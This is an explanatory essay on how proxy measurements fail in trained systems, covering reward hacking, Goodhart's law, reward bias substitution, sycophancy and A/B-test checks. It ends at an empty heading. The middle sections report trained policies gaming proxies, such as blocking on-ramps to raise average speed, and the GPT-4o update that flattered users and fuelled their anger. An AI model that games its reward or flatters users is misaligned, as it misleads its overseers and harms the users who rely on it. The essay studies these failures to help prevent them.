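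When an intervention works, outcome records can understate the risk for the people who most need it. Suppose 60% of a group of struggling students would fail without tutoring and 20% would fail with it. If three-quarters of them received tutoring in the past, the records show a failure rate of 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 60% = 30%. A model trained on these records would predict a lower risk for them than for average students who got no tutoring and failed 40% of the time. A school that gave tutoring to the students with the highest predicted risk would then take it away from the struggling students it had been helping.

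Guerdan and colleagues recommend designing in two steps any system that learns from a proxy. A measurement model first estimates the real target from the recorded labels, past decisions and other data. A prediction model then learns to predict that estimate. Engineers who skip the first step and train directly on re-arrest, for example, assume that re-arrest and reoffending are the same. Engineers can test the prediction model on new cases, but they can't test the measurement model this way because no data set contains the real target.

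Developers can test a proxy indirectly by training a model on it and checking the predictions against other proxies. For example, a child-welfare model trained on foster-care placement should also predict later injuries that bring children to hospital. Hospital data are useful here because they come from outside the child-welfare agency.

Another method is a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the Oracle Test. The evaluator supposes that a model predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what concerns would remain. Perfect predictions of re-arrest would still reflect where police patrol, and perfect predictions of spending would still have mismeasured need in the health-cost study.

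### Does the model predict something else?

A model can predict its proxy reasonably well and predict something unintended even better. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for this. The analyst names one or more acceptable proxies for the target and something the model should not mainly be predicting, such as race. To pass, the model must predict the acceptable proxies better than it predicts the unintended variable.

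The test first converts the model's scores into probabilities, separately for each outcome. This recovers any information the scores contain about an outcome such as race, even if nobody designed them to predict it. For each person, the test then calculates an error for every outcome and ranks the outcomes from best predicted to worst. Randomly shuffling the outcomes within each person gives the average rank expected by chance.

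Passing the test is evidence against the specific problem it checks for, but failing is inconclusive because the model may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small to tell.

Coston tried the test on a simple model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The acceptable proxies were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted less well than all three proxies for 45.7% of applicants, but failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%. Retraining the model to hide information about race did not make it pass.

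The 91% is less striking than it looks because 93% of applicants in this data set are white. If the scores contained no information about race or grades, the test would give everyone a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-average grades, and the guess about race would usually have the smaller error. Race could therefore appear better predicted than grades even with useless scores.

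Another measure avoids this problem and still supports Coston's concern. If one picks a white and a non-white applicant at random, the white applicant has the higher score 89% of the time. A randomly picked student with above-median first-year grades has a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time.

Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The test did not establish that COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25, or better than it predicts being Black. The result for race narrowly missed the threshold, with a p-value of 0.0255 against 0.025. Coston stresses that even a clear pass would not have validated the score, because re-arrest may be a poor measure of crime.

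### What people do and what they say they want

All these tests require someone to choose the target outcome. For recommenders, researchers disagree about whether to infer what people want from their behaviour or to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two approaches on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and spending at least two minutes on a tweet.

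In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and rated whether they wanted to see more like each one.

Overall, readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological set's political tweets, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets were also angrier (by 0.47), more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side.

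Twitter's own experiments had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed did, which is a success if judged by behaviour. People often can't predict what they will enjoy, and a viewer who asks for documentaries but watches comedies every night may just like comedies. Behaviour is also available for nearly every tweet, while survey answers are rare. Participants in this study had to judge about twenty tweets in a row, which may have tired them.

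The case for asking people is that their behaviour includes reactions they don't endorse, such as angry replies to tweets they would rather not have seen. The results for political tweets fit this explanation. The comparison with the chronological feed also helps rule out that people saw hostile tweets only because they followed hostile accounts.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the tweets that each participant said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may sincerely want a feed that flatters their own party, and a platform that provides one satisfies their stated preferences but doesn't necessarily benefit them or anyone else.

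A real platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets, so it might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The study also covered only a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Lasting harm is harder to establish. Guess and colleagues changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and found no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party within three months.

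On this evidence, engagement looks like an acceptable rough proxy for stated preference across all tweets but a misleading one for political tweets. A platform could use surveys to find the topics where engagement and stated preference differ, and give engagement less weight there. It would still have to decide how to handle content that readers enjoy but that may harm others. Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility to the other political side. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side, but it relied on the researchers' judgement that such hostility is bad, which they could not have derived from the clicks or survey answers.

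## Why can a measurement fail once a system is trained on it?

A proxy can match the target outcome in years of past data and still fail soon after a system starts training on it. The past data come from people and policies whose actions weren't aimed at raising the proxy. Training favours anything that raises it, including outputs that were too rare in the past data to affect any check of the proxy against the outcome.

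### Picking the highest score

The output with the highest score often owes part of that score to a lucky error. Suppose a chatbot writes several replies to a prompt and a reward model chooses among them. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For replies that score m,

average true quality = m × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = m / 2

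So replies that score 2 points above average are only 1 point above average in true quality. The other point is error.

True quality falls short of the score, but it doesn't decline. A reply that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 2, so choosing from more candidates keeps improving the chosen reply, though only by half as much as its score rises. The third column of the table shows this steady improvement.

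| Candidates | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's true quality, normal error | Winner's true quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

In the last column, the reward model is perfect except for one reply in 1,000, which triggers a bug and gains a random bonus of 20 to 1,000 points. With 100 candidates the bug seldom appears, and this reward model does better than the noisy one. With 1,000 candidates there is a 63% chance that a reply with the bonus wins. With 10,000 such a reply almost always wins, and because the bonus has nothing to do with quality, the winner is merely average. Statisticians call an error heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. (The bonus here has an upper limit, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has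 the same effect over this range.)

Heavy-tailed error can undo the benefit of selection, but if it is unrelated to quality it can't push the average below where it started. That takes an error that is related to quality. In general, true quality falls as the score rises if

Cov(quality, error) < −variance of quality

Even if higher scores on a proxy went with better outputs in past data, they can go with worse outputs among those a policy reaches during training. For example, videos with more clicks may well be better overall. But many videos with extremely high click rates may have misleading thumbnails, and among these videos more clicks can mean more disappointed viewers.

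### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this happens. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and trained policies on the proxies with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell. The proxies were not designed to match the true rewards, so this figure is a poor guide to how often real proxies fail.

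One geometric explanation treats a policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is then a direction, and training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward. The true reward rises as long as this movement is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. But the possible policies fill only a limited region. When the point reaches the edge, it has to slide along it, and this new direction may be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, in which case the true reward falls.

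Suppose a recommender fills 100 slots, 60 of them with filler that scores 0 on both measured reward and value to the viewer. A useful video scores 1 on both. A lurid video scores 1.5 on measured reward but −0.2 on value to the viewer. Training replaces the filler with useful and lurid videos in proportion to their measured reward, so the 60 slots become 24 useful videos and 36 lurid ones.

| Stage | Useful | Lurid | Filler | Measured reward | True reward |
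|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 16 |
| Filler used up | 44 | 56 | 0 | 128 | 32.8 |
| End of training | 0 | 100 | 0 | 150 | −20 |

While the recommender still has filler videos to replace, the proxy reward and the true reward rise together. Once the filler is gone, the recommender can raise its score only by replacing useful videos with lurid ones, and viewers end up worse off than at the start. Anyone who checked the proxy during the first stage would have found that it worked.

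Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for when to stop training. Designers estimate the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward, then stop once the proxy gains too little for each unit of change in the policy's behaviour. The threshold depends on the angle. In the feed, replacing a filler slot adds 1.3 points on average, while replacing a useful video adds only 0.5. In the paper's simulations, the rule prevented every decline, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle might fall. If designers underestimate the angle, the rule may not prevent a decline at all.

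### Correlated proxies

The correlation between a proxy and the true reward in existing behaviour may be easier to estimate than an angle. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its theory on this correlation. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires only that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward in that policy's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

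In one test using simulated traffic, a few self-driving cars influence the flow among human drivers. The true reward is shorter journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, journeys get shorter as average speed rises. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway could speed up while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so data from normal driving contained almost no sign of the problem.

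The same thing happened in all five of their tasks. Higher numbers are better in each row of this table, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward, base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty for straying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed ignores who is waiting | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out political costs | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
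| Insulin dosing | Puts cheap insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | Small reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering robot | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column rests on a theorem. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

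χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. To compute it, one takes each action's frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the base policy, averages these ratios over the new policy's behaviour, and subtracts 1. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.35 when χ² is 1.44. When χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. If blocking a ramp makes up 1% of the base policy's behaviour and half of the new policy's, χ² is about 24, and the proxy would have to gain nearly 3 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

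The practical advice is to train on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from a base policy. Chatbot developers already do something similar when they penalise a model for changing the probabilities of its replies too much. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that when a task takes many steps, designers should instead penalise changes in the situations the policy brings about. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes almost the same actions as the base policy, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. Training with penalties on actions alone did no better than the base policy in that task.

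The table somewhat overstates how well the method works. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer can't do. In the chatbot task, the "true" reward was a larger reward model, and they found that enough training could exploit that model too.

### The audit gap

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of cases, the audit distribution. During training, however, it scores the policy's own replies, which change as the policy learns. Suppose 5 of 1,000 test replies open with a flattering phrase and the reward model overrates only those five, an error rate of 0.5%. If training on its scores leads the policy to open half its replies that way, the error rate rises to 50%, although the reward model hasn't changed. ChatGPT's goblins and the broken tool calls in Cursor's Composer spread through training in much the same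 way.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence on how much this gap matters. In one study, Wen and colleagues trained policies on ten reward models of varying accuracy. Accuracy on a standard test had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results when the reward model picked the best of several replies, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. Test scores therefore help predict results, but reward models with similar scores produced policies of quite different quality. In another study, the reward model with the highest test score produced the weakest of four policies, but the policies differed by only 1.2 points in single runs, so that result could easily be chance.

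The gap also affects attempts to repair a reward model. Lamparth and colleagues tested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward usually varies with length and subtracts that part. On a set of general prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. That figure pools replies to different prompts, but a reward model that picks the best of 64 replies compares only replies to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On school maths problems, one of the reward models picked correctly 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

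### A length penalty with a side effect

Correcting one bias can also shift the policy towards another, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on scores from a public reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs of 600 steps for each value. The chatbots were then tested on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on trivia questions that require a written answer (TriviaQA), and were asked how confident they were in their trivia answers.

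| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but at λ = 8 the chatbot also gave many more wrong trivia answers and stated them with slightly more confidence. Training without the penalty produced neither problem, so ordinary training on the reward model can't be the cause. A team that checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success, because multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU held steady. The chatbot's agreement with users who challenged a correct answer didn't change significantly.

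Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty removed hedges such as "I'm not sure", which take up space and already tend to lower reward model scores. That is plausible, but they didn't measure whether the trained policy came to rely more on confidence for its reward. Accuracy also fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4, so the penalty may mainly have made the answers worse without a matching drop in the chatbot's confidence. The size of the accuracy drop is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

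### Why audit scores can't settle the matter

A correction can succeed, improve the replies while shifting some other unwanted feature, substitute one bias for another, or go too far and remove something useful. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on an audit distribution can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the testers know the true reward of every reply in that distribution.

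The proof describes each reply by three numbers, which one can think of as length, confidence and quality. The uncorrected reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. In the audit set the three numbers are unrelated, so every test gives the same result in all four cases. What differs is the chatbot that developers start from. If β is the strength of the penalty for straying from that chatbot, then removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature by

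change = −Cov(length, feature) / β

where the covariance is taken over the starting chatbot's own replies. If its longer replies tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, it raises quality.

| Covariance of length with confidence | Covariance of length with quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises, but confidence shifts |
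| 0.5 | Slightly positive | Substitution: quality falls and confidence shifts |
| 0 | 0.5 | Overcorrection: quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The definition counts any increase or decrease in an unwanted feature. In the third row, confidence falls, which isn't what "substitution" usually means.

The result also depends on using an audit set that differs from the starting chatbot's replies. If testers use that chatbot's own replies and know β, they can reweight those replies to estimate what training will do. The estimate fails when training favours replies that the starting chatbot rarely writes, for the same reason that click weighting fails for results that almost nobody sees.

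A second theorem specifies what evidence is enough. Developers need to train one policy with the correction and one without, then compare the true reward and every unwanted feature in their outputs. The proof is short because Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by exactly these quantities. The quantities are hard to obtain because someone must measure true quality and list the unwanted features in advance. The researchers recommend doing a short training run, or picking the best of many replies, with at least two different starting models, and tracking at least length, confidence and agreement with the user. A clean result rules out substitution only among the listed features.

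They also classified 30 published works on reducing such biases and found none that reported all this evidence. In five, performance fell in at least one setting. They found two of these five failures themselves by re-evaluating existing methods, including one by Fein and colleagues that removes a "length direction" from a reward model. That method improved the selected replies for four of five reward models and made them worse for the fifth. Another twelve works reported better results from trained policies or selected replies but did not measure enough other features, and the remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect on performance. Most of these works appeared before anyone had proposed this standard, so the missing evidence doesn't show that their methods failed.

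### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem occurred with ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released over 24 and 25 April made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It tried to please users at the expense of honest or sound advice, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

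The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users given the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to decide whether to hold back the model because of a few people's impressions, despite the good test results. It released the model and later called this "the wrong call".

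By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had just added thumbs ratings to the reward, so good ratings in the test partly confirmed that training had worked and couldn't show whether users were better off. The expert testers relied on their own judgement and noticed something that the A/B metrics didn't capture.

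OpenAI knows from its own records what it changed, what the tests found and what the testers told it, but it is less certain about the cause. Its early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, which would have tested the explanation.

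Invented numbers can illustrate the proposed mechanism. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on the thumbs reward, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the primary reward, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With 60%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the honest one still scores 0.2 higher on the primary reward.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

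### How training amplifies sycophancy

A mild preference for agreement in the reward can become a strong habit in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. In an idealised version of training,

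new odds of agreeing = old odds × M(agreeing) / M(correcting)

where M is the average of e^(k × reward) over replies of that kind, and k sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a chatbot agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreement always earns 0.5 more than correction. With k = 2 the chatbot will agree 54% of the time, and with k = 4, 76%. A chatbot that starts at 1% will reach only about 3% and 7%. The effect is therefore largest where the chatbot was unsure to begin with.

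Rare replies with very high rewards can reverse the effect of training as it gets stronger. Suppose corrections always earn 1, while agreeing replies earn 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and 5 in the other, so corrections earn far more on average. With light training (k = 1), a chatbot that starts out agreeing 30% of the time will agree slightly less often, at 28%. With k = 2, it will agree 93% of the time, because the few agreeing replies that earn 5 become most of its output. A developer who tested the reward only with light training would conclude that it reduced sycophancy. This is the same problem of rare huge errors, but here the errors all favor agreement.

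To measure how often reward models favour agreeing with a mistaken user, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. So optimisation does not inherently promote sycophancy, and it reduced sycophancy on most of these prompts.

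They trace the preference for agreement to the people who compare replies, and propose subtracting a penalty from any reply that agrees with a false belief:

penalty = (1/k) × ln(M(agreeing) / M(correcting))

If the result is negative, no penalty applies. In the first example the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreement. They prove that this penalty makes the smallest change to the trained policy that stops agreement from increasing, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty requires software that can recognise agreement, and a policy could learn to agree in ways the software misses. It also corrects only one bias, so the risk of substitution applies.

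Researchers at Meta are less convinced that human raters are the main cause. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In the three collections of human comparisons it examined, raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as for true factual claims. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, people on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points.

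Written instructions for model judges can also reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rules for 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, the researchers then trained one small Llama model with rules that emphasised it and another with rules that emphasised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%), and the first group's rate was higher for all 20 values.

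The effect is modest, especially since the researchers picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values gave gaps in both directions. The researchers also didn't train a model on the human comparisons, so that evidence is less reassuring than it looks. Under Shapira and colleagues' formula, a small average preference can have a large effect if training is strong enough or if a few agreeing replies earn very high rewards.

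### Patrols that produce their own data

A trained system can also change where measurements take place. Some police forces send patrols where software predicts crime, and the crimes officers discover there become data for the next prediction. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in neighbourhood A and black balls for those in neighbourhood B. Each day an officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching neighbourhood. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of that colour.

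Even if both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the patrols don't settle at an even split. The long-run split is random, and its probabilities depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. One neighbourhood gets more patrols early on by chance, those patrols discover more crime there, and the records then appear to justify sending them there.

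If the crime rates differ at all, the probability that the model sends the officer to the neighbourhood with the higher rate approaches 1, but this can take a very long time. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the number of black balls grows roughly as the number of red balls to the power of 1.1. Starting from ten of each, B's share would on average reach only about 61% after some 2,600 discovered crimes, which would take one officer more than 60 years at one patrol a day. The shift would be much faster with a large force or a bigger difference in crime rates. Over shorter periods, early luck probably matters more than a one-point difference.

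Residents also report crimes, whether or not a patrol is nearby, and these reports weaken the loop. In the example, A has 47.6% of the crime. It ends up with 46.4% of the patrols if reports and discoveries carry equal weight, but 37.6% if reports carry only 10% of the weight. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can reduce the distortion but can't remove it.

They propose changing the software's input data but not the software itself, and show that in their model the system can then learn the true crime rates. One way is to use the weighting that Joachims and colleagues used for clicks. If A gets 20% of the patrols, each crime discovered there counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5, and each one in B counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25. An average day then adds 0.2 × 10% × 5 = 0.10 to A's total and 0.8 × 11% × 1.25 = 0.11 to B's, which matches the true rates. As with search results, this can't work for a neighbourhood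 that never gets a patrol.

The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, which Ensign and colleagues call a generous assumption. If officers record offences in A that they would ignore in B, adjusting for the number of patrols doesn't remove that difference. The model also assumes that patrols don't deter crime and that old records count as much as new ones, whereas PredPol, the best-known product of this kind at the time, gave more weight to recent incidents.

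Sending patrols in proportion to crime may also be the wrong goal. Ensign and colleagues justify it with the case of a city with exactly enough officers to stop every crime. A real city might prioritize violent crimes over minor ones, or take into account the harm that heavy policing does to residents.

Evidence from outside the urn model is limited. In 2016 Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's method on historical crime records from Oakland, California, together with an estimate of where drug users lived. The software kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the estimated pattern of drug use. The crime records were real, but the patrols and their discoveries were simulated.

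## How are measurement problems found in a running system?

The software that learns from a patrol loop's records processes them as normal data. To find a measurement error, operators have to compare the numbers with something they know independently, such as the split they chose for an experiment or an expert's judgement of a few cases. Each comparison reveals only some of the errors.

### Giving two groups the same version

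Companies usually try out a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version (A) or the new one (B) and compares the results. In an A/A test both groups get the same version, so any difference comes from chance or from a fault in the assignment, the logging or the statistics. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a standard textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, has a chapter on A/A tests.

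Operators learn little from a single A/A test. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and it falls below 0.05 in one fault-free test out of 20. If a video app runs 1,000 A/A comparisons of watch time, about 50 should fall below 0.05. If 120 do, the software is probably understating the typical chance difference by about a fifth, perhaps because it counts ten views by one person as ten independent observations. Engineers who relied on that software would too often adopt a new reward formula that had no effect.

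A/A tests can't detect an error that affects both groups equally. If the playback timer adds ten seconds to every view, both averages rise by ten seconds. A/A tests also miss any fault that only the new version triggers, because nobody in the test receives that version.

### Counting the users in each group

Operators can look for that kind of fault by counting the users in each group of a real A/B test. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned split and the recorded one that is too large to blame on chance. Suppose a company plans an even split, and its log contains 50,000 users in group A and 49,000 in group B. The expected number is 49,500 each, so

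χ² = (50,000 − 49,500)² / 49,500 + (49,000 − 49,500)² / 49,500 ≈ 10.1

(This is the ordinary chi-squared statistic for counts, not the measure of policy change with the same symbol.) The p-value is about 0.0015, so chance would produce a gap this large in only about one fault-free test in 700. Lost or misassigned records are a more likely explanation. The ratio alone isn't enough to identify a fault. With 500 and 490 users, the ratio is the same, but χ² is 0.1 and the p-value is 0.75.

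Whether this gap triggers an alarm depends on the company's threshold. The browser extension SRM Checker flagged p-values below 0.01, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, so it would catch the gap. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* gives a threshold of 0.0005, which would miss it. In 1,000 fault-free tests, the looser threshold produces about ten false alarms on average, and the stricter one at most one. Microsoft's engineers report that real mismatches usually have p-values far below 0.0005, so the stricter threshold probably misses few serious ones.

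Losing 1,000 users out of 50,000, or 2%, can distort a group's average because the missing users are rarely typical. Suppose people in both groups watch 60 minutes a week on average, and the 1,000 missing from group B watch 600 minutes each. The recorded average for group B falls to 49 minutes, an apparent drop of 18%.

A team at MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, expecting engagement to rise. The results showed a fall, along with a mismatch warning. Some users had engaged with the longer carousel so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. After the team fixed the filter, the results showed a rise. A policy trained on the filtered log would have learned to avoid the longer carousel, even though people used it more.

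Microsoft found a sample ratio mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests. LinkedIn reported about 10% for "triggered" tests, which analyse only users who meet some condition, and described this as a past problem. SRM Checker's developer knew of no other companies that had published rates, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere or today.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (Fabijan and colleagues, 2019) compares a mismatch to a fever because many different faults can cause it. The paper sorts the causes by experiment stage, drawing on experience with more than 25 products at four companies.

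| Stage | Examples of causes |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Software puts users in the wrong group, user IDs are faulty, or an earlier test still affects behaviour |
| Running the test | One version redirects users to another page or changes how much they use the product |
| Processing the log | Software joins records incorrectly |
| Analysis | The condition for including users favours one group |
| Any stage | Testers enlarge one group faster than the other, or let users choose their own group |

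To find the cause of the mismatch, Microsoft's engineers first check whether it is confined to one segment, such as users of a particular browser. A version that loads faster in that browser may send more of its records before people leave. For a triggered test, which analyses only users who meet some condition, they also repeat the count without the condition. Suppose a shop adds a coupon field to its checkout page and analyses only people who saw the field. Nobody in the control group could have seen it, so the analysis leaves out nearly all of that group. The shop can fix this by including everyone who reached the checkout page.

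Some companies still have to add the check themselves because, as *Automated Sample Ratio Mismatch SRM detection and analysis* (2022) notes, not all testing platforms include one. The paper describes dashboards and chat alerts built for this purpose. Optimizely, which sells testing software, checks the counts continuously, using a method designed for repeated checks. Continuous checking limits how many users a faulty test reaches.

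A perfect split doesn't prove that the data are sound. If the bot filter removed the 1,000 heaviest users from each group, the counts would match and both averages would be too low. The check also doesn't use the recorded values, so it can't detect a broken timer.

### Checking the log

Software can also check individual records, for example by rejecting a view that ends before it begins or asking a nurse to confirm an impossible blood test result. It can compare totals with a separate count, such as comparing the purchases recorded after adverts with the shop's payment records. Timestamps can reveal a faulty join, for example when a stored profile includes views from after the recommendation.

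Engineers also need to count how many records the pipeline discards for each kind of action. Such a count would have exposed the broken tool calls from Cursor's coding model. In the invented example with 40 hard requests out of 100, the discarded share would have climbed towards 40% as the average reward rose.

When a policy makes some choices at random, engineers can also check its log against the probabilities it used. Suppose a recommender randomly shows video A on 20% of visits and video B on 80%. A server counts 10,000 visits, and the log contains 1,600 records for A and 8,000 for B. Dividing each count by its probability gives 1,600 / 0.2 = 8,000 for A and 8,000 / 0.8 = 10,000 for B. Both results should be close to 10,000, so either about a fifth of A's records are missing or its stored probability is wrong. Any inverse-propensity weighting that relied on this log would undervalue A.

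None of these checks can detect a plausible but wrong value. An oximeter reading of 94% is within the device's normal range, arrives on time and is matched to the right patient, even if the patient's true oxygen level is 87%.

### Measuring a few cases more carefully

Finding errors of that kind requires measuring some of the same cases with a better instrument. A hospital can use arterial blood tests, and a chatbot company can pay experts to spend an hour evaluating a reply that a reward model scored in a second. The cases should be a random sample of everything the system does. Existing arterial tests are not a random sample, because doctors order them for patients they worry about, and a sample drawn from the log omits whatever the log never recorded. The sample can also be used to correct a biased proxy statistically.

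Random samples measure common errors well but often miss rare ones. If a bug affects one reply in 1,000, a random sample of 400 has only a 33% chance of including an example. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 replies. Because training favours high rewards, it makes sense to draw some of the replies to be checked from those with the highest rewards. If all the replies with the bug are among the top 1% by reward, they make up 10% of that group, and a sample of 50 from it has a 99.5% chance of including at least one. The random sample is still needed to estimate the overall error rate, which the high-reward sample would badly overstate.

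The sample also has to be recent, because a policy's outputs change as it trains. The better method can have faults too. If experts and the reward model both prefer confident answers, they will agree even when those answers are wrong.

### Watching numbers outside the reward

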